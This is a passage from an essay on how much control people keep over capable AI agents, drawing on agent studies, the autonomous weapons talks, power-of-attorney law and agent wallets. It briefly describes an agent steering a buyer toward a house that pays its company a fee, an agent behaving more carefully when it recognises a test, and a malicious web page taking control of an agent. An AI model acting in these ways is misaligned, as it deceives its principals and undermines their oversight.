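| Approver | Supplies passwords and signs off consequential steps | Makes the smaller choices and stops only when it needs the user |
| Observer | Reads the log and can press an emergency off-switch | Produces the whole report alone |

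Because the model and its tools stay the same in every row, Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design choice. A very capable agent can still consult its user at every step, and a weak one can run alone on a simple task. Under LookOut's rule, by contrast, an agent automatically does more without asking as it gets better at estimating what its user wants.

Two proposals from 2026 would stop extra ability from turning into extra permission in this way. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil compare an agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a manager's approval. They rate an agent's ability from C1 to C5 and its permitted autonomy from A1 to A5. The ability rating only sets a ceiling on autonomy, so an agent rated C4 may be given at most A4, where people set goals and limits but don't approve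 individual steps. Reviewers start at the ceiling and move down one level at a time until the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the company should redesign the system before using it. Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, the highest level at which people still supervise the steps.

In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, a paper for public offices and other regulated settings, Safin and Balta (2026) separate how far an agent acts alone from what it can reach, which they call "agency". At the low end, an agent only reasons about text that someone supplies. With more agency, it can read outside sources and write drafts, and at the high end it can take actions that are hard to undo, such as payments. An agent that scans new laws all night and posts summaries can safely run alone because it can't change any official record. If it could file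 documents, an official should approve each filing.

A personal agent could follow this pattern by reading and drafting freely while its owner approves each payment. Limiting the agent's reach also helps when there is a capability gap, because an agent without access to a bank account can't spend from it, however clever it is, unless it persuades someone to pay. But ExxonMobil has risk advisers to decide on permissions, while the owner of a personal agent has only herself and the company that sells it.

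### What happened when people shared the work

Microsoft later built several of these ideas into a research prototype, Magentic-UI. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that browses the web, handles files and writes code. The agent first drafts a plan, which the user can edit and must accept. The user can take over the browser at any point and hand it back. The agent asks for help only if the request is unclear or its attempts have failed, and it asks for approval for actions that may be hard to reverse.

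They tested it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require research and calculation. Working alone, the agent completed 30.3% of them. In the other runs, a second language model played the user. When this simulated user used the agent's model but had a human-written plan for the task, the pair completed 51.9%. With a smarter simulated user without a plan, the pair completed 42.6%. The agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks with the user who had the plan and 4.3% with the smarter one.

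Help in 10% of tasks can't raise the score by more than ten points, so the agent's questions explain at most half of the twenty-point gain. Much of the gain must have come from the simulated user's comments on plans and from the answers it supplied when the agent gave none, which happened in 18% of tasks with the informed user. The experiment is therefore better evidence for discussing a plan at the start and having someone to fall back on than for asking questions along the way. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a current agent would need less help on tasks of this kind.

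Mozannar and colleagues also watched twelve people each use Magentic-UI for an hour to order a pizza, collect all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site, and work out whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. The participants often edited the plans, usually to add preferences that the agent couldn't have known, and several took over the browser when it went wrong. A better agent would remove most of these reasons for stepping in. But some participants also valued taking over because it let them make decisions themselves, and one took over out of curiosity. Another didn't want to use such agents because of the loss of control.

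Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) appear to report on the same sessions in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, since some quotations are identical, and they counted the mistakes. People working with the agent got one of nine pizza attempts wrong, five of ten recipe attempts and ten of twelve aquarium attempts. In most of the failed recipe attempts, the agent hadn't scrolled down to the examples in the appetiser section. The user could have seen this in the agent's record of its steps, but that record was long and repetitive.

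The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another twelve people. Participants found errors faster, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right. People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With only twelve participants these measurements are rough, but they fit Bainbridge's argument that a person can follow what a machine did without being able to tell whether it did it correctly.

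### When the agent already knows the answer

Suppose an agent becomes very good at estimating what its principal wants. On a typical day it considers fifty small actions and is 98% sure that she wants each one, and an unwanted action scores −3. Acting on all fifty has an expected score of 46, while asking about all fifty scores 44.9. Under this rule the agent should never ask, and she will get about one unwanted action a day. If a mistake scores −50 instead, the agent should ask only until it is 99.8% sure. For any finite loss, there is some probability above which the agent should act without asking. In the off-switch game, a model of whether a machine would let a person shut it down, the machine's deference also depends on its uncertainty about what the person wants.

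One reply is that the agent can't know a goal the user hasn't formed yet. Horvitz's rule assumes that the user either has the goal or lacks it before the agent says anything. But Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people often changed their idea of a correct result while the agent was working, and they expect human review to remain important for this reason even as models improve. This is a good reason to ask more often than LookOut's rule suggests, though it may not last, because an agent that knew its user well enough could predict what she would settle on after seeing the options.

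Asking also has benefits that a calculation about one email leaves out. It gives the principal practice, which Bainbridge's operators lacked, and a chance to notice that the agent's assumptions about her are out of date. A designer could add these benefits to the utilities, but they build up over years and are hard to measure, while the irritation of a needless question is immediate. A company that tunes its agent by watching what users click will see the irritation much more clearly than the benefits.

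Some people want to be asked even when asking brings none of these benefits. A couple would be appalled if an agent registered their baby's name without asking them, even if it could predict their choice with 99% accuracy. In Horvitz's terms, asking has higher expected utility than acting here, even when the agent is certain. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much people care about their skill, although boredom may also have been a reason.

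The rule can take account of this, but only matter by matter. Adding 0.15 to the value of every question would make asking the best choice at every probability, and the agent would then ask about each email its principal opened. So she has to say which matters she wants to decide for herself. Safin and Balta distinguish two kinds of pause, which differ in how well they suit such an instruction. In an escalation, the agent stops because it judges that it should, for example when it is unsure, so escalations become rarer as it improves. A checkpoint stops the work at a fixed step, however confident the agent is.

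An agent doesn't need to estimate what its user wants in order to stop at a checkpoint and ask her. Checkpoints can therefore stay in place even as the agent becomes more capable than she is, although they can't make her answer thoughtfully. When she is competing with other people, the harm from a delay depends on where she puts the checkpoint. She could lose a flat to another tenant if the agent stops before signing the lease, but she loses nothing if it stops to ask about her baby's name.

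## Meaningful human control: a standard borrowed from autonomous weapons

A checkpoint makes an agent ask a person for approval, but that person may lack the time or information to decide well. Campaigners and diplomats have debated the same problem in autonomous weapons since 2013. Many of them want a standard called meaningful human control, which requires a human to control a system in practice as well as formally.

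The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article that requires states to check that new weapons are lawful. In 2013 the group called for meaningful human control over individual attacks. In a 2016 briefing for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that a machine shouldn't use force without any human control, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer signals them to, without understanding the situation, doesn't really have control. The second point applies equally to the woman who approved Fund G.

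The United States had chosen different words a few months before the campaigners. Directive 3000.09, which its defence department issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then finds its own targets. American officials say "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation.

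The directive still requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. Under the American standard, a personal agent could pay bills all month without asking, as long as its principal had set sensible limits and it stopped when it reached them. Article 36's original wording would require the principal to have real control over each payment, which is unworkable for an agent that takes hundreds of steps a day.

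### Where the weapons talks stand

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons restricts weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. Its members agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. They decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block a proposal.

By 2025 the experts' draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Austria and Belgium wanted the stronger word "meaningful", while Israel, Russia and the United States opposed even the milder phrase, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. At the last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead, an important change because "human" now describes only the judgment.

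*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the United Nations session, records the argument. Israel's delegate welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest that people must keep controlling a weapon while it operates. Britain's delegate said that human mechanisms are only some of the controls a weapon needs. Singapore's delegate objected to a proposal that people should be able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation, because in air defence a threat can arrive within seconds, too fast for a human to intervene meaningfully.

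The experts adopted their report by consensus. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the report's statement that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final text no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate states for the record that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and doesn't require constant direct control.

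In October the UN voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a call to negotiate rules. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that members gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding one by the end of 2026.

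Competitive pressure explains at least part of this. At a September meeting to prepare for the conference, Russia's delegate saw big advantages in autonomous weapons and no convincing case for new restrictions, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A country that expects its enemies to use fast weapons has a reason to avoid any rule that would slow its own, even after a vote of 163 to 5.

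### The complaint that the phrase is vague

Some critics think the phrase "meaningful human control" has lasted only because nobody has to define it. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof noted in 2016 that its imprecision had helped it win wide support. The 2026 talks are good evidence of this. Austria wants a treaty and Russia doesn't, but delegates from both endorsed human control, and Russia's added that each state should choose its own methods.

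Vagueness would be a worse problem in a consumer product. A company could tell users that they are always in control because its agent has an approve button. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) tried to close a similar loophole for weapons by supporting the treatment of a weapon as autonomous if it needs only nominal human input after someone switches it on.

Campaigners also care less about the phrase than its critics suppose. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) argues that how a text characterises control matters more than what it calls it. The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross gave a fairly concrete characterisation at the September session. The delegate said the law of war doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself, but people must control its effects in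 each attack by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. The delegate conceded that the draft set no maximum for the area or duration, so the text would still leave a lot to argue about.

A principal can use the same approach with an agent whose reasoning she can't follow. She can limit whom it pays, how much it spends and for how long, then use a bank statement to check that it kept to those limits. She still needs to be clear about how much she has left to the agent. The chair of the weapons talks explained that a weapon still counts as autonomous when people choose a category of targets and the weapon picks the individual targets. Similarly, someone who tells an agent to buy any suitable washing machine under $600 has chosen a category, and the agent chooses the machine.

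### The Patriot crew's minute

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American crew fired a Patriot air defence missile at a British Tornado jet and killed both men on board, Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar. The crew made the final decision to fire. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, they had about a minute to make it.

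The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The crew had trained on generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's actual weapons or to false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. They sent the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself and got no reply. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course, but waiting could have killed them if it had been a real missile.

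Ten days later a Patriot unit shot down an American jet and killed its pilot, Nathan White. A US Defense Science Board task force concluded that the Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. A person trained this way, with a minute to decide and only the computer's account of events, will nearly always agree with the computer. It would be unfair to blame only the crew, since other people had written the criteria, designed the training and sent the battery to war without all its equipment.

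### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out what control requires in such cases. They built on the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's work on when people are morally responsible for what they do. Fischer and Ravizza connected responsibility to the mechanism that produces a person's decisions (*Human-controllable AI*, 2025). Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this idea to combinations of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

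The first is tracking, which means the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so it holds fire when there is a good reason to. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) adds that people must be able to verify this. The Patriot failed at tracking because its crew had a good reason not to shoot down a British jet, but the system's criteria couldn't tell the jet from a missile.

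The second is tracing, which requires at least one human in the chain of design and operation to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for it. Without such a person, a system isn't under meaningful human control, "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive" it may be (quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, 2025). The Patriot crew knew that the decision to fire was theirs, but they didn't know how easily the computer could mistake a jet for a missile. Whoever wrote the criteria may have known that, but wasn't there to see the screen.

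The two conditions don't require anyone to supervise the machine constantly, so they avoid Singapore's objection. But they don't specify what an engineer should build. To address this, *Meaningful human control* (Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) proposes four properties that a system should have. The table applies them to the Patriot and to an agent that manages a household's money.

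| Property | Patriot battery in 2003 | Household money agent |
|---|---|---|
| People specify the morally significant situations in which the system may operate | A procedure suited to heavy missile attacks ran under skies full of friendly aircraft | It pays bills and moves savings, but never borrows |
| People and machine have compatible pictures of the situation | The screen showed a missile, and the crew had little to compare it with | The agent and its owners mean the same thing by "emergency savings" |
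| Each person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | The crew had authority to refuse but little ability to tell when they should | The owners answer for the limits they set, and the provider for how the agent works |
| Clear links connect the machine's actions to people who know they are responsible | The crew knew they were responsible for firing, but the authors of the criteria were remote from it | Records show whose instruction each payment rests on, and who approved that version of the agent |

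The third property is the most useful in disputes over money. Wells Fargo's rule for customers who share their login with an agent does not satisfy this property, because it holds them responsible even for mistakes they could not have foreseen.

### An agent with a household's money

Suppose a couple tells the agent that manages their savings to find the best interest rate. It moves their $6,000 emergency fund to an account that pays an extra 0.5%, or $30 a year, but requires ninety days' notice for withdrawals. The agent has followed their instruction, but when their boiler breaks in January, they can't use the fund for the kind of expense it was meant to cover.

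*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies tracking and tracing to AI agents, distinguishes a person's proximal (immediate) reasons from the distal reasons behind them. An agent can respond perfectly to the proximal reasons and still miss the distal ones, as in this case. A more capable agent should do better, because it would understand what an emergency fund is for. So tracking can hold even when an agent is much more capable than the person, and may improve as the gap grows.

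The couple can also test tracking without knowing much about finance. Tracking concerns how the agent's behaviour changes when their reasons change, so they could tell it that a parent may need paid care in the spring and see whether it plans to keep more cash available. They would probably learn more from twenty such trials than from twenty explanations. However, a very capable agent might recognise a test and be more careful during it.

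It is less clear whose reasons the agent should track, and *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* says the original framework leaves this open. One of the couple may want to pay off the mortgage while the other wants to travel. The paper also reports an argument that the reasons should be normative ones, meaning good reasons for acting, whether or not they move the principal. This makes sense for weapons, since a missile shouldn't respond to a soldier's desire for revenge. In a household, though, it could justify an agent in refusing to send money to an unreliable brother because saving would be wiser. The couple would then no longer make the final decisions about their own money. An agent for private money should mostly track its owners' reasons, including the foolish ones, though it can tell them that it disagrees.

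Tracing is harder to satisfy. If the gap is wide, the couple won't understand how the agent works, however many explanations they read. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* points out that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind systems that involve many people, only some of whom need to meet the conditions. An engineer at the provider or an outside auditor could therefore be the one who understands the agent.

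But this solution shows that the standard is too weak for the couple, because it requires control by some human, not necessarily by either of them. If the provider's engineers understand the agent and the couple don't, the agent could meet the standard while the couple are figurehead principals. The people who design, command and operate a weapon are usually on the same side, whereas a provider may earn fees from the shops where the couple's agent spends their money.

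An auditor the provider didn't choose would be better. The audit needn't be expensive, because one audit can serve everyone who uses the same agent. If it cost $5 million a year and the agent had ten million users, that would be 50 cents per user per year. But an audit covers only the version the auditor tested. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls for rules on who monitors an agent after release, who can suspend its approval, and what happens when it gets an update or a connection to new tools.

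The auditor also needs to know which components make up the system. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) raises this problem for networked weapons, where the sensor that finds a target and the software that confirms it may change from one attack to the next. A household agent might similarly use one price comparison service today and another company's agent tomorrow, and the auditor may have examined neither.

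Even after a good audit, the knowledge is still split between people, much as in the Patriot case. The auditor understands the agent but has never met the family, while the couple know that the boiler is old but not how the agent weighs that fact. If agents became too capable for any engineer or auditor to follow, tracing would fail for everyone. The sensible response would be to let the agent do less, but a provider that did so alone, or waited for an audit before each update, could lose customers to a faster rival. A national law could bind every provider that sells in the country, whereas the weapons talks need the agreement of the states that most want to avoid the rule.

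### What doesn't carry over from weapons

Main and Williams had no say in how the Patriot worked. The case for human control over weapons rests largely on people like them, who bear the consequences of other people's decisions. A household agent mostly puts its owners' money at risk, but some of its mistakes hurt other people, such as a landlord who doesn't get the rent or a child whose college fund shrinks. One partner also can't consent to risking the other's half of a joint account.

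Soldiers also have training and superiors, and armies can discipline them if they are careless. Nobody trains the couple or checks whether they read their statements, so a standard that relies on competent operators will suit them badly. They do have some advantages over the Patriot crew, since few household payments have to go out within a minute and the couple can stop using the agent if they dislike it.

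The biggest difference from autonomous weapons is that people who use personal agents may reasonably choose to give up control. A commander can't waive control on behalf of the people a weapon might kill, but the retired actuary who lets her agent switch funds is giving up control over her own money. Her choice deserves respect as long as she knows what she is handing over and can take it back.

She may still want to hold some decisions to a stricter standard. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* applies a personal form of tracing to scholars who write with AI. The test is whether the person directing the work understood the result and endorses it as their own contribution, so an auditor's understanding wouldn't count. That would be too strict for a gas bill, but reasonable for a letter to a friend whose husband has just died.

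## Power of attorney and the decisions no one may make for you

Lawyers had to work out which decisions one person can hand to another long before there were AI agents. A power of attorney is a document in which a principal gives someone else, the agent, authority to act for them, for example to pay bills or sell a car. People often sign one in case illness or old age stops them managing alone, so it suits situations where the agent is much more capable than the principal.

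### Powers that need their own permission

Many American states have adopted the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a model law. Under section 201, a person can hand over most financial business in general terms, but some powers pass only if the document expressly grants them. In the Utah Code's version, *Authority that requires specific grant* (2024), these include making gifts, changing who will receive a pension or insurance payment after a death, setting up or ending certain trusts, and passing the authority on to someone else. A daughter with a general power of attorney could sell her mother's shares to pay for a care home, but she couldn't give each grandchild $5,000 from the proceeds.

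Even if a power of attorney allows gifts, Section 751.031 of the Texas Estates Code bars an agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant from giving themselves a share of the principal's property unless the document also allows that.

An AI agent's permissions could follow the same pattern. Permission to "handle my finances" would cover paying bills and moving money between the user's own accounts, while making gifts, changing beneficiaries and hiring other agents would each need separate permission. This would prevent people from giving away these powers by accident. But a company could put all the separate permissions on one sign-up screen, and most people would probably accept them with a tap, especially if agents with every permission got more done.

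### What the law leaves undecided

In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* sets the rules for people who can't make a decision because of an impairment of the mind or brain. An adult can prepare by registering a lasting power of attorney, which gives one or more attorneys authority over money, personal welfare or both. If there is no attorney, the Court of Protection can make the decision or appoint a deputy to make it.

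A person has the capacity to make a decision if she can understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, weigh it and communicate her choice. The law presumes that she can, and an unwise choice isn't enough to show otherwise. A deputy has no power over a decision that she can make herself, even if the deputy would choose much better. By the same standard, the pension saver keeps the right to choose an expensive fund even if her agent knows far more than she does.

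When someone does lack capacity, the answer depends on the decision.

| Decision | Who may make it for someone who can't |
|---|---|
| Paying bills or selling a house | An attorney for property, a deputy or the court |
| Refusing life-sustaining treatment | An attorney, if the document expressly allows it, or the court, but not a deputy |
| Making a will | The court, but not a deputy |
| Marrying, having sexual relations or voting | Nobody |

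The last row comes from sections 27 and 29 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. Suppose a man's wife of forty years has severe dementia. As her attorney, he can sell her house and consent to an operation for her. But he can't vote for her, even if she voted for the same party all her life and he is certain she would again. The law lets him make decisions he may well get wrong but not one he would almost certainly get right, so competence alone can't determine who may decide.

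Lawmakers gave no reasons in the sections themselves, but they may also have worried about abuse, because a dishonest care home manager who controlled forty residents' votes could swing a local election. That would be a good reason to exclude voting, though a weaker one if an agent could prove it was honest.

Other laws still allow some of the decisions that the Act excludes. Nobody can use the Act to consent to an adoption for a birth parent who lacks capacity, but the *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* point out that adoption law has its own rules for dispensing with a parent's consent. A child can therefore still be adopted without anyone claiming that the parent agreed. Similarly, section 28 excludes psychiatric treatment that the Mental Health Act already regulates.

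The law treats wills differently from votes, perhaps because not making a will has consequences. If a woman dies without a will, her property passes under default rules, which may leave nothing to the friend who looked after her. If she can't make a will herself, the court can make one for her after considering her past and present wishes, but it can't give that power to a deputy.

### Three reasons to keep a decision

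People have at least three reasons for keeping a decision for themselves: it counts only if they make it, nobody can undo it, or others rely on them to answer for it. These reasons are not equally strong when an agent would choose better than its principal.

Marriage is the clearest case of a decision that counts only if the person makes it. An agent that correctly predicts a woman would say yes to a proposal hasn't agreed to it for her. Promises and apologies must also come from the person, but some kinds of consent can come from someone else. A person with power of attorney can agree to a patient's surgery, presumably because an operation can help someone who never agreed to it, whereas a marriage without the woman's agreement lacks what made it worth having.

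When a decision can't be undone, it matters more that the better chooser makes it, so irreversibility is a weaker reason than it seems to forbid delegation. Suppose a wrong choice would cost $100,000, and the principal would choose wrongly one time in ten and her agent one time in fifty. Delegating would cut her expected loss from $10,000 to $2,000, saving her $8,000. If she could reverse a wrong choice for $1,000, delegating would save her only $80.

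She may not know whether she or the agent chooses better, though. She would need dozens of similar decisions to tell an error rate of one in fifty from one in ten, and hardly anyone buys dozens of houses. Until someone has good evidence about the agent, she has reason to decide for herself, or at least to wait and get a second check. She has a more lasting reason to decide for herself when a decision would stop her from correcting the agent later. For example, if the agent locked her savings for twenty years into a trust that it managed, she couldn't move the money even after the company behind the agent changed it for the worse.

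The Act's rules on who may serve show why it matters that someone answers for a decision. A bankrupt person can't become an attorney for property, and the court can require deputies to provide financial security and submit reports. An attorney for welfare must be an individual adult, while an attorney for property can be an individual adult or a trust corporation. An AI agent is neither of these, so it can't be an attorney, although a trust corporation could presumably use an AI agent.

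Even an agent that makes better decisions than a person can't pay compensation or go to prison. But a company could accept liability for its agent's mistakes and put up money to cover them, which would remove much of this reason for reserving financial decisions for people. A company can't replace the person in every case. For example, a court needs a witness to answer for what she herself saw.

### A proposed list for AI agents

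In *The Interposition Problem*, a 2026 post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, Stefano Valente proposes a "non-delegable core" of actions that an AI agent should never take by itself, even with its user's consent. The post is a forum member's contribution, not Commission policy. Valente gives no affiliation and cites mainly his own papers, so his list is best judged on its merits.

He wants to reserve actions that are both impossible to reverse and closely tied to who a person is. His examples are:

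- starting or ending an important relationship
- making irrevocable financial commitments above a threshold the user sets
- making public statements in the user's name when the stakes are high
- taking medical decisions with irreversible physical effects
- submitting legal filings or binding contracts

In a reply to a commenter, he added the creation of further agents. Utah similarly requires express permission before an agent can pass on its authority.

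Valente's list is broader than his test for it. Ordering a sandwich creates a binding contract but has little to do with who the buyer is, and a literal reading of the ban would stop an agent from buying groceries. Valente also describes the core as independent of user consent, yet a user who sets the financial threshold at ten million dollars has in effect consented to almost everything. Letting users set that threshold is sensible for money. The retired actuary who lets her agent switch funds knows what she is handing over, and a regulator would need a good reason to stop her. The case for ignoring consent is much stronger for a wedding vow, because an agent can't make her vow even if she asks it to.

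### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* reports a survey of 289 American adults who had already used AI. Between April and July 2026, each rated nine everyday tasks from a set of 45, with one task drawn at random from each of nine areas of life. Most of them (62%) had a positive view of AI.

For each task, respondents said how much of it they would want an AI system to do if it could do everything. Overall, 15% of the answers were "the entire amount" and 16% were "none". In travel, 21% would hand over the whole task and 10% none of it. In mental health and emotional support, 10% would hand over everything and 32% nothing. Answers on personal finance were almost evenly split, at 17% and 19%.

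The researchers conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but to ask before confirming any. Yet only 8.8% of the 2,156 classifiable written answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. Two-thirds asked the AI to help or suggest, and the people who wrote them may have taken their final say for granted. The survey didn't ask this question of people who wanted no AI involvement, so the answers probably understate how much control people want to keep.

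Participants who trusted the AI one point more, on a five-point scale, wanted about half a point more automation. Those who worried one point more that life would become less fulfilling wanted slightly less automation, by less than a tenth of a point. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted to hand over more of it. The survey can't show that trust or experience caused these preferences, but if they did, people will keep less for themselves as agents improve. The tasks were things like budgeting and packing lists, so the answers are weak evidence about whether people would let an agent decide whom they marry.

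### Whether AI models leave decisions to their users

An AI can also leave a decision with the user by declining to make it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether 25 AI models do this. They used a language model to write 500 messages in which a user asks the AI to make an important life decision and promises to act on the answer. Another model, OpenAI's o3, scored each reply out of ten, deducting points for faults.

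The average score was 39%. Models typically expressed hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. Anthropic's models averaged 60%, Google's 43%, Meta's 30%, OpenAI's 26% and xAI's 18%. OpenAI's models ranged from 2% to 49%, and o3, which graded its own answers, scored highest among them. But the rankings were nearly the same when three other models repeated the grading for 20 of the 25.

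These scores measure how well a model resists pressure to decide for the user, not how chatbots usually respond. In early trials the models consistently left the decision to the user, so Sturgeon and colleagues added arguments for why the AI should decide, such as the user's stress. It is also debatable whether a recommendation is a fault, since someone who asks a friend whether to take a job usually wants an opinion and can still ignore it. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that some users may prefer models with lower scores, and they don't want developers to treat the scores as targets.

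They assume that people shouldn't rely on today's AI to make a consequential decision after one message, which may stop being true as models improve. They also argue that a person has less agency when someone else is the source of her actions, and this argument doesn't depend on how good the advice is.

A model's behavior can also change between versions. The same researchers tested whether models refuse to act as a user's partner or professional adviser. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, but its Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A user who relies on her agent's behavior to protect her decisions could lose that protection in an update.

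### Choosing from three houses

The main objection to reserved decisions is that an agent can make most of a decision before its principal sees it. Suppose a buyer tells her agent what she wants, and the agent shows her three of the 240 homes for sale in her price range. She visits all three, picks one and signs the contract herself, so legally the decision is entirely hers.

One rough way to measure each party's share of the choice is to count how many times someone would have to halve the list to reach a single home. Going from 240 homes to one takes log₂ 240, or about 7.9, halvings. Going from three to one takes about 1.6 of those, so by this measure the agent made 80% of the choice when it cut the list to three. This overstates the agent's share if most of the homes were hopeless. If only twelve were serious candidates, the whole choice took about 3.6 halvings and the agent made 56% of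 it.

Now suppose that she would score each home out of 100 if she knew it well. Her favourite would be a small house near her sister, at 90. She would give 70 to another house, whose builder pays the agent's company a fee. The agent shows her that house alongside two that she would score at 55 and 50. She picks the house that earns the fee, and she may be very happy with it. Everything the agent told her was true, and an approval prompt wouldn't have helped, because she would have approved. An honest agent could also leave out her favourite if it wrongly assumed that she cared more about a short commute than about living near her sister.

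She can check for this without knowing anything about property. She can get the full list from a property website, pick twenty of the 237 rejected homes at random, and spend three minutes on each. If the agent rejected twelve homes that she would have preferred, she has about a two-thirds chance of finding at least one in that hour. The check works however capable the agent is, because she only has to know what she likes, but she has to choose the sample herself. It is much better at revealing a pattern than a single omission. If the house near her sister is the only better one, she has about an 8% chance of seeing it.

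A second agent's shortlist would add homes and could reveal a wrong assumption in the first one. She could also ask her agent how many homes each requirement excludes. If she learns that dropping the short commute adds 35 homes, she may realise she would accept a longer journey to live near her sister. She can check the number with the website's filters.

Regulators could look for the same problem across many users. Valente calls it "agency laundering" when the user authorises a decision that the agent has effectively made, and he suggests measuring how quickly people confirm and how varied their choices are. If 97% of buyers take the first home on the list, the agent may be steering them, or it may be very good at guessing what they want. An auditor could investigate by adding a randomly chosen home that the agent had rejected to some buyers' lists and counting how often they prefer it.

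People have always chosen from lists that somebody else made, as when an estate agent shows a buyer a few of the houses for sale. But one company's AI agent could filter homes for millions of buyers, so a small bias in it would affect far more people than a bad estate agent does.

Shortlists do less damage when a decision counts only because the person makes it. If a matchmaker introduces a woman to three men and she marries one, her consent is real even though the matchmaker left out thousands of others. Election law protects the options as well as the choice, so even if an agent gives a voter a slanted summary of the candidates, the ballot paper still lists all of them.

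### Protecting reserved decisions from competition

A home buyer who insists on signing for herself may lose the house to someone whose agent can sign at two in the morning. But nobody gains an advantage by letting an agent vote or marry for them, because the agent's act has no legal effect.

Lawmakers could protect other decisions in the same way. For example, they could make a home purchase binding only if the buyer signs it in person at least two days after the seller accepts the offer. Buyers who delegated everything to an agent would then have no speed advantage over those who didn't. The land registry would enforce the rule by refusing to record other sales, so enforcement wouldn't depend on how companies trained their agents. An express-permission rule like Utah's gives less protection here, because a buyer under pressure can grant the permission.

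Such a law would slow every sale, including for buyers who are ill or abroad and would be glad to leave the purchase to an agent. Two days would give buyers time to look at other homes, but many would wait and then sign whatever the agent had prepared. These drawbacks are a good reason to keep the protected class of decisions small.

The method also needs an institution that can refuse to recognise what an agent has done. Registrars and polling clerks can do this for weddings and votes. Nobody checks who wrote a condolence letter, so people will keep writing their own only if they and their friends care about it.

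## Agent wallets: spending limits and levels of authority

A bank or card network can refuse a payment, and in 2026 several companies built agent wallets around this power. An agent wallet lets an agent pay for things without holding its principal's card details. For now, the principal usually approves each purchase, but the companies plan to let her set limits in advance instead and leave the agent to buy what it judges best within them.

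### A purchase in ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. It works through OpenAI's agent, Dots, and at first only ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States can use it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Suppose one of them wants a new kettle. Business Today's *Your chatbot just got a credit card* and The Paypers describe these steps:

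1. She adds her card once, on a secure form.
2. The agent finds a kettle and prepares the shop's checkout page.
3. She sees the shop, the item, the total and the card that will pay.
4. She approves with her face or fingerprint, which creates a record of what she allowed.
5. The card network issues a substitute card number, with its own security code and expiry date, and the agent pays with it.

According to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, the substitute card number works for only one purchase. Neither the shop nor the agent sees the real number, so a malicious web page that took control of the agent couldn't steal the card and use it elsewhere. The approval screen lets her catch a wrong item or an inflated total. It doesn't show her the better kettle the agent passed over, but that is a small loss.

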